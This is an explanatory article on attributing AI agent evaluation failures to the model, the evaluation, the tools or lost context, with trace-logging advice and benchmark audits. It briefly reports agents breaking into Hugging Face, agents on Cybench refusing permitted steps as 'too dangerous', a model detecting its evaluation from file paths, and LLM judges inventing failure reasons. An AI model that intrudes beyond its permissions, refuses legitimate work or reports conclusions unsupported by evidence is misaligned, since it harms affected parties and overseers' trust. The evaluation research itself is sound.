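# Why an AI agent failed an evaluation: telling apart the model, the evaluation, the tools and lost context

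## Why a failed run does not say what failed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools (search a database, execute code, issue a payment) and act over many steps. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and grading the results, usually as pass or fail. Failure attribution means identifying the component that caused a failure and, where possible, the step where the run went wrong.

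A low score may come from a gap in the model's ability or from a bottleneck in the software around the model, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, and the score is the same either way. A developer who blames the model will retrain it or buy another one, but if the fault was in the test or in a broken tool, the new model will fail too.

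### The agent loop

On its own, a language model can only turn one piece of text into another. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, describe it as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. The harness, the software that runs the loop, makes up for both lacks. (Some papers call it a scaffold.)

At each step of a run, the harness builds an input for the model from the standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. This input is the model's context, and it is the only information the model has at that step apart from its training. The model then outputs either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness passes the call to the tool, adds the result to the record and builds the next input. In a long run, the record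 can become too long for the model to take in, and a harness may then replace the earlier parts with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The loop stops when the model submits a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

A grader then turns the finished run into a verdict. The grader can be a rule that compares two strings, a set of software tests, a person, or another language model. It is part of the evaluation, along with the task, the reference answer, the test environment in which the agent acts and, in some tests, a separate language model that plays the user. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says it did from what it did. An agent may end the conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

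If a grader checks the database, an agent can't pass just by claiming success. But the database's contents depend on the model, the harness and the tools together, so a failing grade doesn't show which of them caused the failure. If the evaluation expected the wrong result, the grade itself is wrong.

### One failure, told four ways

In an invented case, a customer buys a $412 Flex ticket with her credit card, cancels it before departure, and writes to the airline's service agent to ask for a refund to the same card. The agent can look up bookings, read the fare policy and issue refunds. When the conversation ends, the grader searches the database for a $412 refund to that card, finds none, and returns "fail".

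In the first version, the airline has changed its policy so that cancelled Flex tickets are non-refundable. The agent received the new policy and tells the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. The reference answer is based on the old policy, so it contradicts the rules the agent had to follow.

In the other three versions, the policy does allow the refund. In the second version, the agent calls the refund tool with the right booking, amount and card. The tool returns a success message but records nothing. The agent tells the customer that her money is on its way.

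In the third, the customer asks for the refund in her opening message, then asks about baggage rules and a later flight. The conversation grows long, and the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that leaves out the refund. The model answers the last question about baggage and closes the conversation.

In the fourth case, the model's input contains the request, the booking and the correct policy. The model applies the rule for Basic tickets to a Flex ticket and tells the customer that her fare is non-refundable.

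All four runs leave the same database and earn the same grade. The first and fourth may even give the customer identical replies. The reply is correct in one run and wrong in the other, and only the policy text distinguishes them. Telling the four runs apart requires a complete trace, the step-by-step record of each run.

Each version needs a different repair. In the first, someone corrects the reference answer and regrades the finished run, and the agent needs no changes. In the second, an engineer has to fix the refund service. For such cases, Microsoft's guidance on triaging failed test cases advises, "Fix the tool, not the agent." In the third, the summarising step has to carry open requests forward. Only the fourth calls for clearer instructions, more training or a different model. The wrong repair can waste money, and it can also make the agent worse. A developer who mistakes the first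 version for the fourth and trains the model until it passes has taught it to pay refunds that the airline's policy forbids.

A run can fail because the evaluation itself is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine of those 25, the expected actions were inconsistent with the policy.

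Failures with the same cause can need different repairs. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the successor benchmark τ²-bench and distinguished references that contradict the policy under any reading from those that record only one of several defensible readings. A clause in the airline policy provides for compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. The agents treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the compensation, while the reference followed the lenient reading. On one task that depended on this clause, three models made four attempts each, and all twelve failed. Changing the reference would only swap one defensible reading for another, so the benchmark's makers have to tighten the clause or accept both outcomes.

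### A test for causes

A replacement test gives "cause" a workable definition that someone can check. A component was a cause of the failure if the run passes when that component is swapped for a working one and the others are held fixed. Here is the test applied to the refund case.

| Cause | What to replace | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The outdated reference answer | The grading only |
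| Tools | The refund tool, with one that writes the refund | The run from the refund call onward |
| Context | The summary, with one that includes the request | The run from the first step after the summary |
| Model | The misreading of the fare rule, with a correct reading | The run from that step onward |

The replacement in the first row takes the least work, because the agent's work can stay as it was. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports this kind of replacement on RuleArena Tax, a benchmark in which models compute tax from written instructions. In one case, the instructions say to subtract one line from another and to enter zero if the result is zero or less. The subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The program behind the reference answer kept the negative number and arrived at a refund of $387, so the grader rejected a response of $703 owed. Xiao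 and Cai restored the zero and changed no other operation. The reference became $703 owed and the same response passed, so the reference had caused that rejection. The correction changed 27 of the benchmark's 300 reference answers.

Rescoring old responses doesn't fix every fault in an evaluation. If the error is in something the agent read, such as the policy text or the simulated user's messages, correcting it changes the agent's input, so the old responses are no longer valid. Xiao and Cai therefore separate corrections that allow rescoring from those that require new responses.

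Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher found rigid grading, ambiguous task descriptions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After bug fixes and a switch to a less constrained harness, the same model scored 95%, so most of the original failures were not simply beyond its ability. Because both changes were made between the two scores, it is unclear how many of the 53 points came from fixing the evaluation and how many from changing the harness.

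Chance also makes the test harder to interpret. Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents on four scientific tasks, five times per configuration, and found that about 54% of the variance in score among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration. If the refund agent passes six times in ten without any repair, a single rerun after a useless repair has a 60% chance of passing, which would make the repair look effective. The test compares the pass rate with the original component to the pass rate with the replacement, and estimating either rate takes repeated runs.

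The answer also holds only while the other components stay the same. In the same experiments, a longer time limit raised the average score of the largest model's completed runs but lowered it for the two smaller models, although more of their runs finished. Testing whether the time limit was holding the agent back would therefore have given opposite answers depending on the model.

Two components can each be necessary for a failure. For example, a refund tool might fail on the first attempt and return a vague "request received", and the model might then close the conversation without looking the booking up again. The run would have passed if the tool had written the refund, or if the model had noticed the missing record and called the tool a second time. Both the tool and the model caused the failure, so it has no single cause.

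Cao proposes that something similar happens in τ²-bench. Both the retail and airline policies have gaps, but the retail tools reject further changes once an order has been modified, so an agent cannot act on a doubtful reading. The airline tools leave much of the checking to the agent. Policy gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. If Cao is right, the failures require both an ambiguous policy and a permissive tool. Cao acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, because the airline policy is also more complicated, and two domains are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of permissive tools.

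Faults can also hide one another. If the refund tool is broken and the summary has also dropped the request, the run will still fail after either one is fixed, so a test that fixes one component at a time will wrongly suggest that neither is at fault. When a failure has several causes, Microsoft advises fixing the evaluation first, then the agent's configuration, and rerunning the affected cases after each change.

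Xiao and Cai found two errors that cancelled out in a reference program for a tax case. The program counted the $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out her own, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000. Fixing only the double count lowers the total to $2,000, which is wrong. A repair that makes the result worse is therefore poor evidence that the repaired part was correct.

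### Where the boundaries run

The harness can be behind two of the four causes, tools and lost context, because it both dispatches tool calls and manages what the model sees. A failure is a tool fault if the harness mishandled a tool call, for example by passing on a refund of $41.20 when the model asked for $412, or by losing the tool's reply before the model ever received it.

Its choice of what the model sees is classed as context. This covers the faulty summary and what El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call hidden truncation. In hidden truncation, a prompt exceeds the model's limit and the server drops the end of it without warning, so the model fails a question it never saw.

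If information was in the input and the model didn't use it, the failure is classed as the model's. Microsoft's guidance instead classes it as a context problem when an agent asks again for something the user already provided, without first checking whether the user's earlier message was still in the input. The first rule is stricter, but it is awkward to apply when a model overlooks a sentence in a very long input that it would have used in a short one, because either trimming the input or using a better model would fix the failure. The rule's advantage is that anyone who has the input can apply it by searching for the sentence.

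Tools and evaluation also overlap, since many benchmarks supply the tools. Faults are better classified by what the faulty part does than by who built it. If a refund tool fails to record a refund, that is a tool fault even if the benchmark's makers built the tool. If a tool correctly returns a wrong fare stored in the test database, the fault is in the test environment, and so in the evaluation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) documents a case where classifying by who built the part would mislead. The official τ-Bench repository included a ready-made agent whose worked examples contained actual benchmark tasks. The flaw was in the agent's harness, even though the agent came with the benchmark.

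### The same problem one level up

A person or program has to read the trace to identify the cause, and that reader can fail in the same four ways. A reviewer may check the refund run against last year's policy. The log viewer may cut off long tool results. The reader may work from a summary that omits the step that mattered, or may have everything in view and misread it. Often the reader is a language model acting as a judge. El Filali and Bedar call this a "recursive dependency" because the judge's biases and failure modes affect the verdict. Microsoft lists judges that invent a reason for failing a response, such as claiming that it omits the return policy when the policy is plainly there. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues observe that the tools evaluators use to inspect traces "themselves require evaluation". They cite the investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke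 into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged the limits and biases of doing so. Checking the judge takes another reader, who can fail in the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that this leads to an infinite regress, but hold that even an imperfect reading of a trace provides evidence that outcomes alone cannot.

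## Recording a trace that can settle the question

A person or program diagnosing a failure can use only what the software recorded during the run. Kirgis and colleagues name missing context (instructions, actions or outcomes that nobody logged) as the most common obstacle to analysing agent logs. They divide what a log should contain into inputs, execution and outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the harness's settings, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution covers every step of the agent loop, including error messages. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, its rubric (the written criteria for a pass) and its decision, because an unstable judge or a brittle matching rule can give a clear result a misleading score.

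The harness builds a new input at every step, so a trace needs the full text of each input as the harness sent it, along with the material the agent started with.

### What each record can prove or exclude

The table applies this to the refund agent, whose run ended without a $412 refund in the database.

| What to record | What it can prove | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model input at every step | Context loss, if the customer's request is missing from a later input | Context loss, if the request, booking and fare policy are all there |
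| The model's output at every step | A model error, if the input was complete and the output contradicts it | A model error at that step, if the output asks for the right refund |
| The raw arguments and result of every tool call | A tool fault, if the right arguments produced an error or a wrong result | A fault in the refund tool, if the model never called it |
| The database before and after each change | A tool fault, if the tool reported success and wrote nothing | A fault in the refund tool, if the correct refund appears |
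| Versions, settings and limits | That a time, step or cost limit ended the run | A changed model, tool or policy as the reason why two runs differ |
| The grader's input, rubric and decision | An evaluation fault, if the expected result contradicts the policy | A grading error, if the rubric fits the policy and the grader applied it correctly |

Most of these verdicts require comparing two records. With the broken refund tool, the success message alone suggests that the tool worked, and the database alone doesn't show whether the call failed or the model never made it.

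The log should record tool replies word for word. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The benchmark's error messages contained the evaluation's full file path, including a folder named "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later. If the log had reduced each reply to the word "error", they could not have found the problem in the log.

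The model's words can also change a diagnosis. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and got unexpectedly low scores. In the low-scoring runs, some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A refusal scores zero, just as a failure from lack of skill does. Their list of settings to record includes the temperature (how random the model's word choice is), the reasoning mode, the token limit, the maximum number of iterations and any sub-agents.

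Systems with several agents need more detailed traces. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds the identity of the agent behind each step, the handoffs between agents, the timing and status of each step, and the decisions of guardrails, which are checks that can block an action. If a guardrail blocked the $412 refund and the trace omits that decision, the refund tool looks broken. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared published logging systems and found that most record the inputs and results of operations, while fewer record the permissions behind an action or the model's reasoning.

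Wang and colleagues also distinguish recorders built into the harness from recorders at its boundary, where requests go out to a model or a tool. A recorder inside the harness can directly log which agent acted and at which step. A recorder at the boundary captures the request as it was sent, but someone then has to match it to the agent and the step. Few systems combine the two. The refund agent would need both, since the harness's own log may show $412 when the tool received a request for $41.20.

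### Why a log of outputs is not enough

Suppose the airline's log holds only what the customer and the agent wrote. In the version of the case where the summary dropped the request, the log begins with the customer asking for her $412 back. The agent then answers questions about baggage and a later flight and closes the conversation. A reader of this log will probably conclude that the model ignored the request.

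But the log would contain the same lines if the summary had kept the request and the model had overlooked it. The input to the last model call distinguishes the two failures, because it shows whether the model received the request.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, that a sequence of outputs shows the order of events but not the information each component had when it acted. They examined 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that stores outputs without inputs, and judged at least 21% of them impossible for a developer to attribute reliably.

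### How much complete traces help

To measure the effect of the missing inputs, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete traces. Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Both systems worked on GAIA and AssistantBench, whose tasks require web research and several steps of reasoning. The remaining 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs bugs in real software. Its planning, orchestration and tool-use modules count as components.

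Each of Chen and colleagues' records begins with metadata: the task, the system's agents, prompts and tools, and its design documents and code. For every step, the record then lists the component that acted, its complete input, its output and, where the system exposed a tool call, the tool's name, arguments, result and status. The agents sent their requests to a relay program, which stored each one, forwarded it to the model and stored the reply, so nobody had to change the agents' code. Each trace also comes with a working copy of the system that produced it.

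Three people with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems labelled the failures. For each run, they named the responsible component and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake doesn't count as decisive if a later component was supposed to catch it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier later fails to catch it, the verifier is the responsible component.

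The annotators first worked alone and marked the cases they were unsure of. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, and then reviewed samples of one another's labels. Agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so at 0.64 the annotators disagreed 36% as much as they would have by chance. They were experienced developers reading complete traces, so even a full record evidently leaves some doubt about which step was decisive. It is unclear how many runs the two figures are based on, because the paper describes the annotators as dividing the runs evenly among themselves, but alpha requires runs that at least two people labelled.

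Chen and colleagues then had language-model judges predict the labels, and withheld parts of the trace to see what difference it made. The best method that used only the trace was an agent that could list the outputs of all steps and open the input and output of any one of them. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and scored as follows.

| What the judge could read | Right component | Right step |
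|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is a relative gain, calculated from the right-hand column (0.30 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1.76). Step accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, or about 29 more runs out of 220. Even with the full trace, the judge named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. It still did far better than random guessing, which would be right roughly once in 25 tries, since the runs averaged 20.5 model calls in Captain-Agent and 29.3 in Magentic-One.

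Component accuracy rose by 22% in relative terms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information than finding the component. That conclusion depends on comparing relative gains, because in percentage points the two gains are almost equal, at 13 and 12.

Inputs and metadata helped most together. Compared with outputs alone, adding metadata raised step accuracy by 2 points, adding inputs raised it by 6, and adding both raised it by 13. This is probably because a reader can assess an input more easily when they also have the component's role and instructions.

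The judge in these tests also had the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-Agent, the test results. Without this information, its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% in identifying the component and from 30.3% to 26.1% in identifying the step. This is another reason to store what the grader used.

Letting the judge restart the system helped less. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the system with a correction at each one, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs with the step correctly identified, and component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. (The paper's "10%" for the step is again relative.) The reruns stopped after three steps, so they didn't test whether a correction would have made the whole run pass, and the small gain is weak evidence about what complete reruns could achieve.

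TraceElephant's labels place every failure somewhere in the agent system. It has no label for a wrong reference answer, and its records have no field for a grader's rubric or decision. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking suspect steps and tests it on TraceElephant and three other benchmarks. The method is narrower still, accepting only model actions as candidates. Accuracy on such benchmarks measures how well a judge locates a fault inside the agent, so a judge could score perfectly and still blame the model whenever the test itself was wrong.

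### Which contents locate a fault

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed parts of the trace more selectively. They generated 216 faulty runs in which one component picks a valid record, but not the one the task calls for. Several steps later, a tool that is working correctly updates the wrong record, and a final check fails. Five recent models had to decide whether each run contained a fault and, if so, where it began.

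With full traces, the models found the originating step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to the general fields that map onto OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does. The models still detected failures almost perfectly, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases, and 99% of their answers named the later step where the wrong update happened. A monitoring system that detects failures reliably can therefore still be almost useless for diagnosing them.

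When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decisions, no model found the origin of a single fault. When they removed the tool and state information, four of the five models did as well as before or better. The evidence was in the decision content because every injected fault was a wrong selection and the tools always worked. A reader would still need the tool records if the tools were broken.

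Zhu and Pu also ran the five models on TraceElephant. Step accuracy was 9.6% to 24.3% with the content in place and zero when they redacted it. These results are not comparable with the 30% that Chen and colleagues reported for older models, because Zhu and Pu shortened every request to 3,000 characters.

A judge doesn't have to read everything the recorder stores. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering the candidates improved all six attribution methods it compared, and credits the improvement to evidence that limits irrelevant detail while preserving the context of each call. The filter should work on a copy of the trace, because a detail that is irrelevant to a model error may be the only evidence of a tool fault.

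### What a recorder cannot capture

A relay between the harness and the model records the request, which can differ from the text the model receives. Providers may add their own instructions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that some build tool calling into the request format. Hidden truncation also happens on the server, after the relay has stored the whole prompt. The provider's count of input tokens (the word fragments that models process) may reveal the cut if it is well below the length of the request. Hidden instructions are harder to detect. A developer can at least record the model version and date of each call to avoid mixing runs from before and after a known change.

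Dubois and colleagues point out that the model's reasoning is available only for some models and set-ups. We can still prove without it that the model misread the fare rule, because the input contained the Flex rule and the output applied the Basic rule. But we can't tell whether the model mistook the ticket or the rule. In their comparison with Who&When, Chen and colleagues regard the missing inputs as the more important gap. Some programs reconstruct plausible reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues stress that this text is inferred and that the agent never produced it. It should be labelled as reconstructed if it goes into the trace.

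Complete inputs also contain whatever users typed, including card numbers and medical reasons for cancelling a flight. Chen and colleagues limited the risk by using public benchmark tasks and a browser without personal profiles, and by filtering and inspecting every trace before release. An airline recording real customers can't rely on public tasks and clean browsers. Blanking all the content would protect customers, but Zhu and Pu's redacted traces were nearly useless for locating faults. It is better to give each private value its own placeholder and use it throughout the trace, so that a reader can still see that the payment came from card A and the refund went to card B. The amounts, fare types and policy text can stay. When outsiders need transcripts that contain private material or trade secrets, Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with restricted access.

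Storage can grow much faster than the length of the run. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness sends the whole record at every step, the inputs of a 100-step run come to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. A recorder can avoid the repetition by storing each message once and listing, in order, which messages made up each input.

Deleting the early steps would also save space, but it would remove evidence from the part of a run that can be hardest to diagnose. When the decisive step was in the last third of a Magentic-One run, judges found it 52% of the time, compared with only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes become visible only after later steps fail. Incomplete runs are also worth keeping, because a run that crashed halfway may be the failure a developer has to explain. Dubois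 and colleagues filter out incomplete runs before analysing a set of logs, which can be sensible for statistics.

Some things a run depended on can't be restored. A harness can save a test database and load it again, but it can't bring back last month's version of a website or undo a real card payment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web-search benchmark, changed in some way within a year. Stored tool replies help as long as a rerun makes the same calls. But a repaired agent may look up a fare that the original agent never requested, and the harness will have no stored reply to return.

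### A completeness check

A judge may fail to report that a trace is inadequate. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs with identical visible records but faults of different origins, and instructed the five models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. All five did so when the record was sparse. When the record looked detailed, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time.

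The following check comes before any attempt at diagnosis. For each item that fails, note which cause it leaves open.

1. Choose a model call near the end of the run and rebuild its exact input from the trace. If this is impossible, context loss and model error remain indistinguishable at that step.
2. Follow each important tool call from the model's output to the arguments that reached the tool, the raw reply, and the text that entered the next input.
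3. Compare the environment before and after every action that should have changed it. A success message is no substitute.
4. Find out why the run stopped: a final answer, a limit, a crash or a block by a guardrail.
5. Confirm the versions of the model, harness, tools and policy, and the settings of this particular run.
6. Open the grader's input, rubric and decision, and check that the grader received this run's submission and final state.
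7. Look for missing step numbers, truncated text, redacted values and summaries that have replaced the original messages.

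## Checking the evaluation first

The evaluation is the first of the four possible causes to rule out. In the version of the refund case with the outdated reference answer, a developer who doesn't notice the error can still produce a detailed diagnosis that names the step where the agent refused the refund, the policy sentence behind the refusal and a new instruction that would prevent it. That diagnosis would be wrong, because the agent was right to refuse. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise dealing with problems in the environment first when testing capability, because they can confound the measurement.

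Checking the evaluation becomes more valuable as agents improve, because broken tasks make up a larger share of their failures. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to pass, they account for 10 of the 70 failures of an agent that passes 30 tasks, and 10 of the 20 failures of an agent that passes 80.

### Five checks

| Check | What points to a fault |
|---|---|
| Submit the reference solution to the grader | It fails |
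| Run an agent that does nothing | It passes |
| Compare pass rates on each task across models | No model passes, or stronger models fail more often than weaker ones |
| Read the instructions against the grader | The grader demands something the instructions leave out, or ignores something they require |
| Read the simulated user's messages against its own instructions | The user asks for something else |

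If a reference solution fails its own grader, something other than the agent is broken. The evaluation can still be at fault when the reference solution passes, because the agent may not have enough information to reach that solution. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instructions tell the agent to use a file called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference program reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv, so an agent that follows the instructions analyses the wrong data. For this reason, it helps to also submit a solution written by someone who has read only the instructions.

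Running the do-nothing agent checks for the opposite fault, a grader that passes an agent that should fail. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), a post by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reports that τ-Bench once counted empty responses as successes. In the refund case, if the customer's ticket is non-refundable, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which is also what an agent that never replies would leave. The task may be sound, but passing it means little unless the grader also checks that the agent told the customer she can't have a refund.

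A task that no model passes may just be hard. A task that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones is more suspicious, since difficulty alone should have the opposite effect. For example, if the reference answer wrongly requires a refund that the policy forbids, a careless model that pays it will score better than one that reads the policy closely and refuses. With only a few attempts per model, though, such a reversal can easily be chance. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading three other kinds of run: those that ended close to a step limit, which can be a sign of poor tooling or task design; those where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one; and those that passed in suspiciously few steps.

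A good run can fail when the grader requires something the instructions leave out. El Filali and Bedar describe a grader that looks for a file at a path the agent was never given, so the test measures guesswork. The instructions and the grader can also contradict each other. Another ScienceAgentBench task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. A bad run can also pass if the grader doesn't check everything the instructions require.

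Simulated users need checking too, because they can stray from their script. In the τ-Bench Airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues examined, one simulated customer booked a new flight that wasn't in the script, another confused the direction of a flight, and a third cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. An agent that follows such a customer's instructions will leave the database in a state that doesn't match the reference. A reviewer needs the customer's script to spot this, and the agent's trace may not include it because the agent never sees it. If the customer strays in a single run, the reviewer can discard that run and repeat it, but if it strays often, someone has to rewrite the script and run every agent again.

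### The τ-Bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues found their 25 faulty tasks using runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first drafted a rubric from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric, then Kirgis and colleagues checked each task by hand.

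Under the rubric, the judge skips any run that passed. For a failed run, the judge checks first whether the agent broke an explicit rule in the policy, and then whether it ignored something the user plainly asked for. If either is true, the judge attributes the failure to the agent and stops. Otherwise, the judge looks for a fault in the benchmark: a reference that conflicts with the policy, a reference that conflicts with what the database returned, or a request with several reasonable readings of which the reference accepts only one. This order keeps the benchmark from being blamed for the agent's mistakes. But if an agent makes a mistake on a broken task, the judge stops before finding the task's fault, so the auditor needs more than one run of each task.

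| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference conflicts with the policy | 9 | The reference cancels a booking although the customer has no qualifying reason |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer's script refers to a "wasted" certificate without defining the word |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The grader rejects correct actions because of a data-type error |

The three tasks in which the customer strays are among the eight with ambiguous instructions. The database and grading errors include an upgrade tool that changes a booking's price but not its cabin, which is a tool fault as defined here. The policy conflicts are also open to dispute. Three of the nine concern certificates granted in the reference without a change or cancellation. They apparently rely on the same clause that Cao, who audited the successor benchmark, thinks can defensibly be read in two ways.

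Kirgis and colleagues score the models by pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts at a task passed, the estimate for that task is C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5), where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to pick five attempts out of n. This measure is strict, so an agent that passes eight of ten attempts gets only 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. The average pass^5 across the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

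The faulty and sound tasks each make up half of the benchmark, so an overall score of 20.8% and a score of 40.0% on the sound tasks mean that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Removing 25 tasks with scores near zero would roughly double the average even if those tasks were merely hard, so only the manual check of each task is evidence that they were broken. Kirgis and colleagues started their search from tasks that agents almost never passed, so they were more likely to notice faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. This pushes the corrected score up.

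They say the original benchmark masked some of the models' capability, which was "under-elicited by nearly 50%". This assumes the models would do as well on the 25 faulty tasks, once repaired, as they did on the other 25. Checking that would require repairing the tasks and running the models again. The average over the whole benchmark could then be anywhere from 20%, if the models failed all 25 repaired tasks, to 70%, if they passed them all.

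A separate audit supports most of the list. It appears in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of which of an agent's actions turn a success into a failure. Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own work that this group at Amazon had found many of the same faults. The Amazon group flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them are also on the list of 25. Counting the 21 tasks that neither group flagged, the two audits agree on 41 of the 50. If both groups had picked their tasks at random, they would be expected to agree on 25. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

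Nine tasks remain in dispute, five of which only Kirgis and colleagues flagged. In two of those five, the simulated customer departs from the script, which may be an easy fault to overlook. Another has the same fault as a task that the Amazon group did flag, so its omission from the group's list looks more like an oversight than a difference of opinion.

The judges were less selective than either group of people. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. An auditor can use these flags to decide which tasks to check first, but removing every flagged task would also discard a large share of the sound ones.

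The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since adopted a corrected set of tasks. The main results on its *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* page are based on this curated set, and the results for all 50 tasks remain available for comparison.

### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair. To pass, its change must satisfy the tests that came with the original repair, which the agent can't see, and must not break anything that worked before. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems, which OpenAI selected after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems.

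Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem description didn't ask for. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

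One problem requires changing pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the report, so a working fix that uses another name fails before the tests can run. In another problem, the original repair fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The report describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only what the report describes will fail. Submitting the reference solution would not have exposed either fault, because it uses the right function name and fixes all three bugs, so a reviewer has to compare the report with the tests.

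The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it can't be extended to the whole set. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, and there may be more because nobody audited the other 362. If those 82 were impossible to solve, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure progress.

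Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being repaired, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned in training. Passes on seemingly impossible tasks therefore deserve as much suspicion as tasks that every model fails.

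OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI published the reports and test code behind its main examples, so outsiders can check those faults.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as the replacement, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents with access to the code then ran tests and examined failed attempts on the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged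 task and together counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

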